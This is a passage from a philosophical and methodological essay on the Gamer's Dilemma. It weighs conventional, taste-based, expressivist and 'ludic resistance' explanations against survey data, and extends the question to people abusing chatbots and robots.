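2. In those same cases, virtual sexual assault is morally impermissible.
3. Gamers cannot defend a morally relevant difference between the two acts in those cases.

The narrow dilemma can hold even if context has a large effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate acceptability from 1 to 7 and that any rating above 4 counts as acceptance. On level one they give murder 6.1 and sexual assault 4.6, and each further level lowers both ratings by 0.4. Assault falls below 4 on level three and murder only on level seven. On levels three to six people accept murder and reject assault, although context affects both acts equally and the gap between them stays at 1.5 points. Showing that realism or control changes people's verdicts, as later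 experiments have tried to do, therefore does not dissolve the dilemma. It would dissolve only if the gap closed, or nearly closed, when the two acts had the same setting.

Montefiore and Formosa say that their claims about the middle levels need empirical support. In a note to *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma*, Ramirez accepts much the same test. If people still judged the two acts differently when perspectival fidelity and context-realism were held constant, the dilemma would still stand.

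These factors are hard to hold constant. Virtual killers often use guns from a distance, whereas sexual violence is nearly always at close quarters, and psychologists have found that people judge harm more severely when it involves direct contact. Moving an act off screen makes it less vivid and less personal, as Ramirez notes, so an experimenter cannot easily tell which change mattered. A study that also equalised how long the victims suffer would beg the question, because it would remove the difference that Coghlan and Cox consider morally important.

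### Games, chatbots and robots

This problem is worse in comparisons between games and AI systems. A video game, a companion chatbot and a physical robot differ at once in how much the user controls, how real the encounter seems, whether the other party is physically present and whether it answers. By Ramirez's criteria, a text-only chatbot is surprisingly realistic even without graphics, because typing to it looks just like typing to a person and its replies fit what the user has said. An open-ended chatbot also resembles a simulation game in Ali's sense, because users can do as they like and the designers supply no plot. Both accounts therefore predict that people will object more to abusing the chatbot than to killing a pedestrian in *Grand Theft Auto*, whether or not they believe the chatbot has a mind.

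Suppose one group reads about a player whose character tortures a captured guard in a fantasy game, and another reads about a man who threatens his companion chatbot for an evening. The first group gives an average acceptability rating of 5.5 and the second gives 2.5 (the figures are again invented). The scenarios differ in at least eight ways, so the three-point gap cannot be attributed to fiction alone.

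| Feature | Game scenario | Chatbot scenario | In a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | A story within a game | Ordinary use | The only difference |
| Choice | The mission requires torture | The man's own idea | His own idea in both |
| Control | Four presses of a button | He words every threat | He words every threat in both |
| Setting and viewpoint | A fantasy kingdom, seen from behind the character | A present-day text chat | The same text chat |
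| Replies | Two recorded cries | Pleas that answer his words | The same transcript |
| Duration | Under a minute | An evening | An evening in both |
| Motive | To finish the mission | Unstated | The same stated motive |
| System | A fixed script | A language model | The same model |

In the horror-story experiment, only one group learns that the man is acting out a story. That group may assume that the story's writers devised the threats, or that the man means no harm, so both versions also have to state who chose the words and why. But on Ali's account, a story makes an act acceptable partly by giving it a purpose, so a study that states the man's motive in both versions may underestimate the effect of fiction.

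Games should also be distinguished from fiction. Ali (2022), in *The video gamer's dilemmas*, separates a dilemma about acts in games from dilemmas about virtual representations and partial reproductions of acts, which can occur outside games. He imagines a developer who places a character in an editing program and commits a virtual murder or a virtual sexual assault to check for a glitch. She is not playing a game, but people might still think the sexual assault worse. A chatbot user may likewise tell a story without playing a game, or play a word game that tells no story. Researchers studying fiction should therefore use the word "story" and not mention games.

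People also tend to mistreat robots and chatbots in different ways. They kick robots and insult chatbots, and a kick can break something expensive. To isolate the effect of a body, researchers could have the same voice make the same pleas in response to the same insults, once from a robot across the table and once from a telephone.

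## The view that they follow fictional convention or taste

If people judge virtual murder and virtual sexual violence differently even in the same setting, as Montefiore and Formosa expect, the customs of games may explain why. In 2009, Luck considered a simpler version of this idea as the first of five possible ways out of the dilemma, namely that virtual murder is socially acceptable and virtual sexual abuse is not. He found this insufficient because social acceptance is not itself a morally relevant difference. People presumably accept one act and reject the other for some reason, and the gamer needs to know that reason.

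In *Resolving the Gamer's Dilemma* (2016), Young raises the further difficulty that if morality is based on local custom, the same game could be wrong in one country and permissible in another. Societies differ over which sexual images they prohibit, as some Japanese comics illustrate.

Both objections concern justification, but a custom can explain a verdict without justifying it. Rouillé (2024), in *Ludic resistance*, therefore thinks the explanation Luck dismissed should be reconsidered. It might provide an error theory, an account of why people find something convincing although it is false.

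### From context to convention

Montefiore and Formosa first concede a good deal to the philosophers who think that context decides. They invent a medieval game in which a prince must commit one of two wrongs, a killing or a sexual offence. In one version, the sexual offence happens off screen after a single menu choice, while the killing is long and graphic and makes the player keep pressing buttons. Another version reverses the presentation. Montefiore and Formosa expect many players to object more to whichever wrong the game shows at length. However, in both versions the off-screen choice also keeps the peace and the graphic one starts a war, so players may simply prefer peace.

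They also accept Levy's objection about making inequality erotic when it is applied to realistic games designed to arouse their players. But such games belong on the upper levels of *How Low Will You Go?*, where players would probably recoil from the murder mode too, because at those levels it resembles footage of a real killing.

On the middle levels, the graphics are crude and most of the content is in the story. A novel can follow an abuser's thoughts without arousing its readers or satisfying any wish to commit abuse, and Montefiore and Formosa think this kind of game can too. If so, Levy's objection no longer applies, and the players' different reactions to the two modes need another explanation.

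Montefiore and Formosa look to the history of killing in games to explain why players accept it more readily than sexual violence. Shooting became a standard activity with *Space Invaders* (1978) and *Asteroids* (1979), and remained one in *Doom* (1993) and *Max Payne* (2001). The targets are typically enemies who fight back, so killing them looks like war or self-defence. Montefiore and Formosa suggest that this acceptance of justified killing has spread to killing in general. A player of *Grand Theft Auto V* may see little difference between running over a gangster, someone who might be a gangster and a passer-by. Sexual violence has no accepted form from which tolerance could spread.

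Games lack a similar custom of sexual assault for a moral reason, however. Killing can be justified, as in self-defence or a just war, but sexual assault never is. Montefiore and Formosa treat this as part of the explanation, alongside the popularity of shooters, and it could be a large part. If games developed a custom of killing because killing is sometimes right, the custom comes from a moral distinction, even if players no longer think about it.

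The history also explains only why people tolerate virtual killing, which custom excuses, and not why they condemn acts that custom doesn't excuse. Perhaps condemnation is the ordinary moral reaction to an enacted wrong, and convention suspends it for killing. Luck reads the argument in roughly this way, as a challenge to the claim that virtual murder is morally permissible. Montefiore and Formosa therefore need a separate account of the condemnation, and they offer several possibilities.

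### Taste, tropes, aesthetic conventions and the suberogatory

Each of these possibilities differs from familiarity, which is a person's experience of a medium or a kind of content. Two people with equal experience can differ in taste, and someone with no experience can know a convention.

Taste is what a person likes or dislikes without thinking that anyone whose taste differs is doing wrong. Montefiore and Formosa compare refusing to play certain stories with refusing to eat insects. Experience doesn't always change a taste. A food critic may have eaten crickets fifty times and still dislike them.

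A narrative trope is a story element that recurs so often that audiences know how to take it. When thieves in a heist film knock out a guard, few viewers worry about his injuries. Someone who knows this trope from films may think nothing of knocking out a guard in the first video game she plays. An aesthetic convention concerns form, or how works of a certain kind present things. For example, a dying woman in an opera can sing for ten minutes, and a dead enemy in a game can vanish and leave a pile of coins. A newcomer can learn either rule from a friend in one sentence, and someone who has known it for years may still find it silly. Tropes and aesthetic conventions are both fictional conventions because they depend on expectations that an audience shares.

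An act is suberogatory when it is bad but not forbidden. A train passenger who refuses to change seats so that a couple can sit together is within his rights, but he is being mean. Even if he has refused a hundred times before, the refusal is no less mean.

This last category fits badly on a list of non-moral explanations. Calling the passenger mean is a moral criticism, even though he has broken no rule. A respondent who judges a game this way has a moral ground for her answer and would object only to the word "impermissible". If a survey offers her only "wrong" and "not wrong", she will probably choose "wrong", and the researchers will count her with people who want the game banned.

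These distinctions lead to different predictions. If familiarity produces tolerance, experienced players should be more lenient than newcomers, which data on gaming experience can show. A convention that everybody knows should affect both groups about equally. Taste should matter most when respondents imagine playing the game themselves, because someone who merely dislikes the content has no reason to mind a stranger playing it at home.

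### Luck's reply

Luck replied in 2023 that conventions can influence a judgement without being its whole basis. People in Iran and France probably differ over whether wearing the hijab is permissible. Local custom explains some of the difference, but religious convictions and beliefs about human rights may also explain some of it, and these in turn affect the customs. He thinks the same may be true of games, and that only empirical work can settle how much convention contributes.

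Luck compares two theories of why players accept virtual murder, one conventional and one moral. An advantage of the conventional theory is that, if it is true, the dilemma is no longer a conflict between moral intuitions. The moral theory leaves the puzzle unsolved, since someone still has to find the moral difference, but it covers more cases. Players of *The Sims* can shut an innocent character in a room without doors for simulated years, and players of the fantasy game *Skyrim* can rob innocent people. Hardly anyone objects to either act, but Luck expects many people to object to a game in which players shout homophobic insults at gay characters. A history of games about shooting aliens and soldiers cannot explain this pattern, because neither imprisonment nor theft involves killing.

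Someone who defends the conventional theory could look for more customs, such as adventure games' long practice of rewarding players for emptying other people's treasure chests. But if she adds a custom whenever players tolerate a wrong, without other evidence for it, she has only redescribed their tolerance. A very broad custom would not help either. Luck points out that if games had made virtual harm in general acceptable, players should be equally relaxed about the insults and about sexual violence.

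The conventional theory needs evidence about customs that is independent of the judgements. Researchers could count how often popular games include each act and note whether the games present it as normal. Minor wrongs that games rarely include would be especially useful. Few games let players jump a queue, for example, but probably few people would condemn one that did. If so, the lack of a custom is not enough to produce condemnation, and something about the act must matter too.

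Even a well-documented custom can have moral grounds. Many newspapers withhold the names of people who report sexual assault. An editor may do this only because it is standard practice, but the practice exists to protect people. Games may avoid sexual violence for a similar reason. Publishers, regulators and players may have kept it out because they objected to it morally, and later players may have inherited that judgement as a custom. If so, a study that found people following the custom would not rule out moral grounds for it.

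Tracing a judgement to a custom does not always undermine it either. That depends on whether the custom has any connection with the truth of the judgement. A sign giving a shop's closing time is good evidence if the present owner put it up last week, but not if the previous owner left it there.

Applied to games, this could weaken the tolerance of murder more than the condemnation of sexual violence. If early designers chose shooting because moving targets were easy to program, the resulting custom is no evidence that virtual murder is permissible. The custom of avoiding sexual violence has a better foundation if publishers had good reason to think it degrading. The history that Montefiore and Formosa tell would then give the gamer a reason to doubt his tolerance of virtual murder, but no reason to accept virtual sexual violence. Nobody has yet established which of these histories is correct.

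### Custom as a source of morality

Not everyone thinks moral and conventional grounds can be separated neatly enough to treat them as rivals, as the argument has so far. In *Players, Characters, and the Gamer's Dilemma*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2019) propose approaching the puzzle through aesthetic engagement rather than permissibility and harm. They still describe the difference between the two acts as ethical, although Young reads their account as offering a non-moral one.

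Young gave an expressivist answer to the dilemma in 2024. Expressivists hold that someone who calls an act immoral is expressing disapproval rather than describing a moral fact that is independent of people's feelings. In Young's version, which he calls constructive ecumenical expressivism, the speaker disapproves of some property and believes that the act has it. People may therefore condemn virtual sexual abuse for different reasons, one because she thinks it increases suffering, another because he thinks it violates God's law, and a third because she thinks it is a vice.

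Young argues that when enough people share the attitude, their agreement creates a norm, which becomes their society's standard. The norm is more robust if people support it for many different reasons, since it can then survive the loss of one. A reason counts only if it is internally consistent, no available evidence refutes it, and the person who holds it is open to changing her mind. Even "it's just wrong" can count, so a respondent who keeps her judgement although she cannot give a reason for it (moral dumbfounding) can still contribute to the norm.

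Young can accept what Montefiore and Formosa say about taste and still reject their conclusion. One person's disgust at a game would not by itself make the game impermissible. But when that disgust supports the same verdict as many other people's reasons, it helps to create a norm about what to permit. Young regards such a norm as moral even though society created it, so he counts the judgement as fully moral.

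In *Can Young's constructive ecumenical expressivism resolve the gamer's dilemma?* (2018), Luck had already concluded that the theory does resolve the dilemma but has limited appeal. Slavery illustrates his main worry, since the theory seems to permit it in any society that does not sufficiently disapprove of it. Young replies that people can still compare societies, and that a norm supported by a wider range of sound reasons is morally superior. This helps, but a society that profits from a practice tends to produce many arguments for it. A slaveholding society might appeal to scripture, prosperity and tradition. Young's requirements would exclude some of these arguments, but they also allow a society to remain justified by its own standards until it meets evidence its members can recognise.

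The disagreement also affects how researchers should interpret people's explanations. Suppose a hundred respondents all condemn a game. Thirty mention harm, thirty mention disrespect, twenty mention bad character and twenty say only that it is wrong. Young would see a robust moral norm supported by several reasons. Someone who suspects convention might see a hundred people with the same learned reaction, most of whom found a respectable reason for it afterwards. Researchers cannot tell which interpretation is right from the stated reasons alone, but they might be able to with an experiment that removes one of those reasons.

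### Refusing to play

Rouillé starts from imaginative resistance, an unwillingness or inability to imagine what one is meant to imagine in a fiction, often for moral reasons. The philosopher Kendall Walton gives the example of a story in which the narrator says that a woman called Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Readers readily imagine the killing, but they will not imagine that it was right. They usually conclude that this is only the narrator's repellent opinion.

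A player controls the character and uses "I" to describe what it does, so she has no narrator to blame for its actions. Rouillé argues that a player asked to take part in an act she finds abhorrent can therefore distance herself from it only by refusing to play. He calls this "ludic resistance", from the Latin for game, and describes it as unwillingness rather than inability, since such games are easy enough to play.

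He then asks why sexual violence triggers the refusal when murder generally does not. On his view, sexual violence presupposes that one group is subordinate to another, while murder often takes place between equals. Players refuse because they do not want to act as a dominator, even for an hour. The same should apply to games about persecuting gay people or committing racist crimes, but not to ordinary theft or false imprisonment. His account therefore explains the cases from *The Sims* and *Skyrim* that were a problem for the conventional theory. He also expects players to resist less when they identify less with the role, as when they merely watch another character commit the act, and perhaps when the design is too ridiculous for anyone to take the role seriously.

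Rouillé grants for the sake of argument that the two virtual acts do not differ morally, so people who call only one of them impermissible are mistaken. They are really reporting that they refuse to play. Yet they refuse because of something morally important, domination, and he adds that turning sexual violence into a game is wrong because it makes the violence fun. This brings him close to asserting the moral difference he had set aside, although he criticises the game's design more than the player. On his account, people judge the player's act wrongly, but the feeling behind their judgement responds to a moral feature of the game.

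A survey could test part of this by asking, for each game, whether it is wrong to play it and whether the respondent would be willing to play it. On Rouillé's account, the two answers should correlate closely, and both should depend on whether the act involves domination. Researchers would also need to ask why respondents refuse, because many people would refuse a tedious game without calling it wrong. If many people condemned a game that they would willingly play, that would count against his explanation.

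### Chatbots as characters

The same ideas apply to conversations with chatbots if users treat the chatbot as a fictional character. Chatbot fictionalism is the view that they do. On this view, a user who apologises to a companion chatbot or asks about its day need not believe that it has feelings. She goes along with the idea that it does, as a child does when he says goodnight to a toy bear. Nobody has to announce a story for this to happen, so a conversation that researchers describe as ordinary use may already be a kind of fiction to the user.

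People who approach chatbots in this way may apply the rules of fiction, some of which make abuse seem harmless. A villain in a horror story is supposed to threaten his prisoner. In comedy, it can also be acceptable to attack a machine. In the film *Office Space* (1999), three office workers carry a faulty printer into a field and beat it to pieces, and the audience is on their side. A respondent who thinks of a chatbot as an irritating piece of office equipment may see a man shouting at it in much the same way.

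Other conventions work in the opposite direction. Writers have portrayed mistreated robots sympathetically for about a century. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", a visitor to a factory wants to free its robots. In the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a crowd enjoys watching people destroy robots until one robot begs for its life, and then the crowd turns on the showman. Anyone who knows such stories will recognise a man as the villain if he torments a chatbot that pleads with him to stop.

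Very few people have spent an hour listening to a chatbot plead, but many know the story of the abused robot. Fiction may have prepared people to object to such a scene, so we can't assume they object only because fiction has left them unprepared for it. If fiction has prepared them to object, convention would raise condemnation of chatbot abuse while lowering condemnation of murder in games.

Rouillé's account also suggests one reason the chatbot scene might be harder to tolerate. A player can attribute the killing to a character on the screen, but the man at the keyboard writes the threats himself and has nobody else to attribute them to unless a role-play gives him a part. Rouillé does not discuss chatbots, but his reasoning about domination implies that people should resist degrading a companion that represents a woman more strongly than they resist wrecking a printer.

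Researchers could test directly whether the stock story influences people's judgements. Half the respondents would read a summary of a film in which a mistreated robot wins the audience's sympathy. The other half would read about a film in which a robot's apparent distress is a trick, as much of it is in *Ex Machina* (2014). Everyone would then read the same transcript of a man tormenting a chatbot. If the first group condemned the man more strongly, fiction would have affected their judgement.

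That result alone would not show that the verdict was merely conventional. Stories about abused robots nearly always imply that the robot can suffer, and a respondent who has just read one may think it a little more likely that the chatbot can too. She would then have a moral reason for condemning the man, even though the belief behind it came from a film. The researchers would also need to ask everyone how likely it is that the chatbot feels anything. If the two groups' ratings still differed among people who were certain that it feels nothing, convention would probably be affecting their judgement in some other way. This evidence would be weaker than the main comparison, because respondents would be randomly assigned a summary but would not be randomly assigned their beliefs about the chatbot.

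## What experience of games and fiction explains

Hemmingsen summarises two explanations of the dilemma that John Tillson proposed. According to Tillson's Inoculation Thesis, simulated violence is so common that people have become used to it and wrongly regard virtual murder as acceptable. According to his Taboo Thesis, people have learned to react to virtual sexual abuse more strongly than is morally justified.

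Both explanations could be true, but they would affect survey answers differently. Some adults have played shooters for thirty years, while others have never held a controller. If exposure to simulated killing inoculates people, these two groups should give different answers. Nearly everyone who grows up in a society absorbs its taboos, including people who never play games, so a taboo may produce no difference between the groups.

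### Two surveys of fictional wrongdoing

Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024) published the first experimental test of the dilemma, *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma*, online in 2023. They asked people to reflect on imaginary game scenarios in which the act was murder or sexual abuse, the victim was an adult or a child, and the virtual environment was high or low in realism. The scenarios covered all eight combinations of these features (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). Because both acts occurred equally often at each level of realism, the difference between them can't be explained by the murder being cartoonish and the sexual abuse lifelike.

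People still judged the two acts differently, and the difference was statistically significant. Realism also made a significant difference in most conditions. Whether the victim was an adult or a child made no significant difference in most conditions, which fits the broader version of the dilemma with an adult victim, although a non-significant result does not rule out a difference. Respondents' self-perceived gaming experience, weekly hours of play and integrity affected the results, but gender did not.

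As Hemmingsen points out, respondents found both acts unacceptable, to different degrees, so only the comparative form of the dilemma remains. For the Inoculation Thesis, this means that decades of shooter games have at most reduced these respondents' objections to virtual murder.

Montefiore, Formosa and Polito (2024), in *Extending the Gamer's Dilemma*, then tested whether the same difference appears outside games. They recruited American adults through Prolific, an online survey recruitment service, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. After removing five people who failed both attention checks, they had 682 participants. Each person read one of eight vignettes, chosen at random, with 83 to 87 people per vignette.

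In the game version, the respondent sits down at home with a new game called "Casey's World" and directs a character named Casey around a realistic modern city. By holding down a button, she makes Casey murder or sexually assault an adult stranger, who screams and begs Casey to stop. Other respondents read about the same events in a film, a novel or a choose-your-own-adventure book, whose readers decide at various points what happens next. Of the four media, only games and films have pictures and sound, and only games and choose-your-own-adventure books put the audience in control.

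Before reading, everyone learned that the scenario was fictional and that they should judge the fictional act, not its real equivalent. They then rated how morally acceptable it was for them to have made Casey do it, or to have watched or read about it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Later they answered eight general questions, about murder and sexual assault in each of the four media, which did not refer to Casey at all. Here are the averages that Montefiore and colleagues report:

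| Comparison | After one vignette | In the general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 4.14 | 4.47 |
| Sexual assault | 2.90 | 3.76 |
| Low control (films, novels) | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| High control (games, choose-your-own-adventure books) | 2.74 | 3.42 |
| Books of both kinds | 3.66 | 4.20 |
| Films and games | 3.39 | 4.03 |

After the vignettes, the act gap was 1.24 points. Control made a larger difference, 1.56 points, which matters for the theories about control and realism. The difference between page and screen was 0.27 points, and it came from people rating novels above films. People rated games and choose-your-own-adventure books almost the same.

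Montefiore and colleagues report no interaction between the act and the degree of control in their vignettes, so adding the two effects gives a reasonable estimate of the average rating for each combination. Murder comes to about 4.9 in films and novels and about 3.4 in the two media with high control. Sexual assault comes to about 3.7 and 2.1. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so respondents on average leaned towards accepting murder in films and novels and towards rejecting the other three combinations. The dilemma's first claim, that virtual murder is permissible, therefore fits their view of films and novels better than their view of games. They might have been less disapproving if Casey had run over a pedestrian, since the vignette describes a prolonged, "shocking and gruesome" attack on a pleading victim.

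If the conventional account is right, and players accept virtual murder because arcade shooters made killing a normal part of games, then people should find murder more acceptable in games than in media without that history. Choose-your-own-adventure books never had an equivalent of *Space Invaders*, yet people judged wrongdoing in them much as they judged it in games. In the general questions, the gap between murder and sexual assault was somewhat larger on screen than in print, because people rated sexual assault lower on screen and murder about the same in both.

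A defender of convention can look for a custom that all these media share. Montefiore and Formosa already appeal to cultural and media conventions in general, not only those of games. Hemmingsen reports that a colleague in media studies, on first hearing the dilemma, explained it by the long cultural history of turning murder into something aesthetic through stylised depictions that keep the real act at a distance. Detective novels fit that description well. But if the custom belongs to storytelling as a whole, someone who has never played a game may know it as well as a lifelong player.

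The act gap was also smaller in the general questions, at 0.71 points. This may be because these questions were less vivid, or because each respondent now rated both acts, one after the other. A person who has just marked murder as acceptable because "it's only fiction" may notice that the same excuse applies to the next act and change her answer. If so, part of the gap depends on people not comparing the acts directly. This remains a guess, because the vignettes and the general questions differ in many ways.

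### The players' greater tolerance

Montefiore and colleagues asked people to rate their experience with films, novels, choose-your-own-adventure books and video games, from 0 (none) to 7 (very experienced). Only experience with video games significantly predicted how acceptable people found the scenarios. More experienced players gave more lenient ratings, with a correlation of 0.16 over all the scenarios together.

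That is a weak correlation on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes with gaming experience, which is under 3 per cent. A rough conversion of the published figures into points suggests that a person whose gaming experience is one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) above average rates a scenario about a third of a point higher than a person of average experience. This is about a quarter of the act gap.

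Games may have made these people more tolerant, as the Inoculation Thesis implies. It is just as possible that tolerant people choose to play games and that people who find virtual killing repellent soon stop. Age could also produce the correlation if younger adults play more and judge fiction more leniently. Participants were nearly 46 on average, and the researchers adjusted for experience with the four media but not for age.

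Players may also know more than non-players about why people kill characters in games. Montefiore and Formosa describe the philosopher Mildenberger's distinction between three ways of acting in a game. A player may kill a character because she is playing someone who wants to, because she wants to progress in the game, or because she wants to upset a friend who is watching and has asked her not to. Mildenberger, who was writing about multiplayer games, thinks only the last can be objectionable. An experienced player who reads that "you make Casey murder" a stranger may assume that the game requires it, while someone who has never played may imagine wanting to do it. In that case, experience would have made people more lenient by teaching them about players' motives, which are morally relevant. A correlation between experience and tolerance is therefore not necessarily evidence against moral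 grounding.

Gaming experience went with leniency towards novels and films too, if the correlation holds for them separately. This is curious, because people who had merely grown used to games should be more relaxed about games in particular, and keen readers about novels. Montefiore and colleagues find the special role of game experience puzzling and call for research on it. However, their analysis does not rule out that readers are more relaxed about novels. They estimated one effect of reading experience for all 682 people, of whom only 169 had read a vignette about a novel, so an effect confined to those 169 would be heavily diluted. To find it, researchers would have to test whether experience of a medium matters more when the vignette is set in that medium.

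The question about video game experience also does not directly measure exposure to simulated violence, the supposed cause of tolerance in the Inoculation Thesis. Someone who has played only *Tetris* for decades can truthfully report being very experienced without having encountered any violence in a game, and someone who has never played a game may have watched several hundred murders on television. Weekly hours of play, which Formosa and colleagues also recorded, have the same limitation. Asking people which games they have played, and what they did in them, would give a better measure of exposure.

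### Whether experience changes the act gap

The dilemma concerns the difference between two acts, and the players' general leniency says little about that. Someone might be more relaxed about murder and sexual assault in equal measure. What the Inoculation Thesis predicts is more specific. Players see a great deal of simulated killing and hardly any simulated sexual violence, so experience should raise their ratings of murder much more than their ratings of sexual assault. A simple equation keeps the two patterns apart:

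rating = a + b(act) + c(experience) + d(act × experience)

Here "act" is 1 for murder and 0 for sexual assault, and "experience" is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below the average. The number a is the rating that someone of average experience gives to sexual assault, and b is that person's act gap. Each extra standard deviation of experience changes the rating of sexual assault by c and the rating of murder by c + d, so the act gap grows by d, which is an interaction effect.

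Montefiore and colleagues in effect estimated this equation without its last term and with added terms for medium and control. Including experience hardly changed the effect of the act, which in both analyses accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation that the other factors did not explain. A reader might conclude from this that the act gap has nothing to do with experience.

That conclusion does not follow, because random assignment gave the people who read about murder and those who read about sexual assault about the same mixture of players and non-players. Adjusting for a characteristic that the groups share equally cannot change the difference between them by much. It can only account for some of the variation within each group, which makes the difference slightly easier to detect. With the adjustment, the F statistic for the act, which compares the variation between groups with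 the variation within them, rose slightly from 91.15 to 93.86.

A tasting experiment shows why this matters. Half of a large group tries black coffee, the other half tries lemonade, and the lemonade gets better marks. Adjusting for how much coffee people usually drink will not change the average difference, because both halves include the same number of coffee drinkers. Yet habitual coffee drinkers may like both drinks equally, while everyone else finds the coffee undrinkable. Discovering this requires comparing the gap in marks among coffee drinkers with the gap among everyone else, and that comparison corresponds to d.

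The published averages and the correlation are consistent with very different values of d. Both columns in the table below reproduce the average ratings of 4.14 and 2.90 and an overall correlation of about 0.16. The "newcomer" is one standard deviation below average in gaming experience, and the "player" is one standard deviation above.

| | Experience raises both ratings equally (d = 0) | Experience raises only the rating of murder (d = 0.64) |
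|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, murder | 3.82 | 3.50 |
| Newcomer, sexual assault | 2.58 | 2.90 |
| Newcomer's act gap | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Player, murder | 4.46 | 4.78 |
| Player, sexual assault | 3.22 | 2.90 |
| Player's act gap | 1.24 | 1.88 |

Gaming experience explains none of the act gap in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, the gap is three times as large for players as for newcomers, as the Inoculation Thesis predicts. Montefiore and colleagues do not report an estimate of d, so readers cannot tell which column is closer to the truth.

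Their vignette study could detect only a fairly large interaction effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a sample of this size would have about a four in five chance of detecting a d of 0.36, which corresponds to a gap of 0.88 points for newcomers and 1.60 for players. A test would often miss anything much smaller. This is a common problem with interaction effects, since researchers are estimating a difference between differences.

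The eight general questions offer a better way, because every respondent rated both acts in all four media. Researchers can subtract each person's average rating of sexual assault from their average rating of murder and see whether this gap increases with gaming experience. This removes the large differences in how strictly people judge fiction in general, so the estimate should be considerably more precise. Researchers would not need new participants. However, people who rate the acts side by side may try to be consistent, which could shrink their gaps.

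Even a clearly positive d would be hard to interpret, for two reasons. First, ratings cannot go below 1, and many people already rate sexual assault close to that. If a newcomer and a player both give it a 1, the scale hides the difference between them even if the newcomer objects far more strongly. Murder ratings are nearer the middle, so they can still show such a difference. Experience would then seem to affect only judgements of murder, even if it affected both. Second, d would not show that playing caused the difference, because nobody assigned people to play games. People who mind sexual violence in fiction but not killing have more reason to take up shooters, and that would produce a positive d even if playing had never changed anyone's mind.

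### A convention that everyone shares

If the general questions gave a precise estimate of zero for d, that would count against the idea that personal exposure to games creates the act gap. It would not count against fictional convention, because a convention that everyone knows does not vary between players and non-players. In Britain, for example, learners and drivers with forty years' experience both keep to the left, so experience makes no difference to the side they choose, although the choice is entirely conventional.

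American adults who never play games still grow up with crime dramas, war films and murder mysteries. They know that stories are full of killing and that audiences are supposed to enjoy it. They also know, at least roughly, that games involve a lot of shooting. If this common knowledge produces the act gap, a survey of Americans will find the same size of gap whatever respondents' experience of games and fiction. To test whether the convention explains the gap, researchers need to compare people who differ in how well they know it.

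Montefiore and colleagues recommend repeating their survey with representative samples from other countries, since attitudes to fictional wrongdoing differ between cultures. A little comparative work on games exists. *Play Across Boundaries* (2024) compares transgressive experiences that 59 people in Japan and 51 people in the United States had while playing. Participants described killing and destruction, and some had used a game as a "moral hall pass", a chance to do things that are forbidden or socially unacceptable elsewhere. The Japanese participants mentioned 44 different games, from *Grand Theft Auto* to *Pokémon*. But participants were describing their own transgressions, not rating how acceptable an act is, so their accounts cannot be used to tell whether the act gap is larger in one country than in the other.

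Even with proper ratings, a difference between two countries might be moral rather than conventional, because people in one may take sexual violence more seriously in real life. A comparative survey should therefore ask about the real acts as well. If two populations agree on how wrong real murder and real sexual assault are, but differ in the gap between their ratings of the two acts in fiction, their storytelling customs become a much more plausible explanation. If the fictional gap follows the real one from country to country, convention explains little of the difference.

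Changes over time can provide similar evidence. In 1976, the arcade game *Death Race*, in which players drove over crude stick figures, caused a public outcry in the United States. Players of *Grand Theft Auto V* run over lifelike pedestrians, and many find it unremarkable. People are no more tolerant of real hit-and-run drivers than they were in 1976, so growing used to such games is a natural explanation. The comparison is only suggestive because it sets the loudest critics of one decade against the players of another. Researchers would need to ask new samples the same questions every few years and allow for changes in moral opinion, particularly about sexual violence, which many societies discuss far more openly now than fifty years ago.

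An experimenter can avoid these problems by assigning the exposure at random. Adults who rarely play could spend two months with either a game that involves frequent killing or an equally absorbing one without any. Both groups would then judge murder and sexual assault in a game that none of them had played. If inoculation occurs, the first group should be more tolerant of murder, with little change in their view of sexual assault. Because of the random assignment, neither prior taste nor age could explain the result.

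But two months is short compared with a lifetime of stories, and participants would already know that fiction is full of murder. Finding no effect would be only weak evidence against the theory, because the exposure may have come too late to matter. Researchers also could not ethically assign people to play games about sexual violence for two months, so an experiment could test only half of the theory. Comparisons between countries and decades involve much larger differences in exposure, but they give weaker evidence about causes. A convincing case for convention would probably need both experiments and comparisons of this kind.

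### Stories about machines and time spent with them

People who read a lot of science fiction may be more concerned about robots, or less, but a survey can't establish that the stories caused the difference, because someone who already wonders whether machines could feel is more likely to pick up a novel about them. Experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen participants something to read, although it is usually much shorter than a novel.

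The largest recent set of such experiments tested a claim found in many stories, though it did not use stories itself. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette experiments with 2,702 participants, run after three pilot studies with another 374. The experiments described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither. Both descriptions increased moral consideration, sentience more than autonomy, but autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening.

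The participants read about one particular AI, but their greater moral consideration extended to AI in general. A film about a single suffering robot could therefore plausibly affect how viewers judge the abuse of a chatbot, by persuading them that machines can feel.

A film also conveys more than one claim at a time. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient made people think it more autonomous, while describing it as autonomous had a weaker effect on how sentient it seemed. Viewers who see a robot weep may therefore also think it has plans of its own. Since autonomy did more than sentience to make AI seem threatening, stories about machines can push opinion in opposite directions. *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*, for example, are unlikely to leave an audience with the same feelings. If researchers ask only how much science fiction people watch, the two influences may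 cancel out and lead them to conclude wrongly that fiction has no effect.

Backstories raise a similar difficulty. In the earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues review, people showed more concern for an AI when researchers emphasised that it resembled a human, behaved helpfully, acted autonomously or was capable of experience. A typical robot's backstory suggests several of these traits in a few lines. It may include a name, a favourite corner of the laboratory and a habit of helping lost visitors. If participants then hesitate to damage the robot, they may think it can feel, or they may not want to destroy something with a history, as people dislike throwing away a grandfather's watch. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a second group an equally long history that doesn't suggest a mind, describing the factory that built the robot and the three cities where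 it has been displayed.

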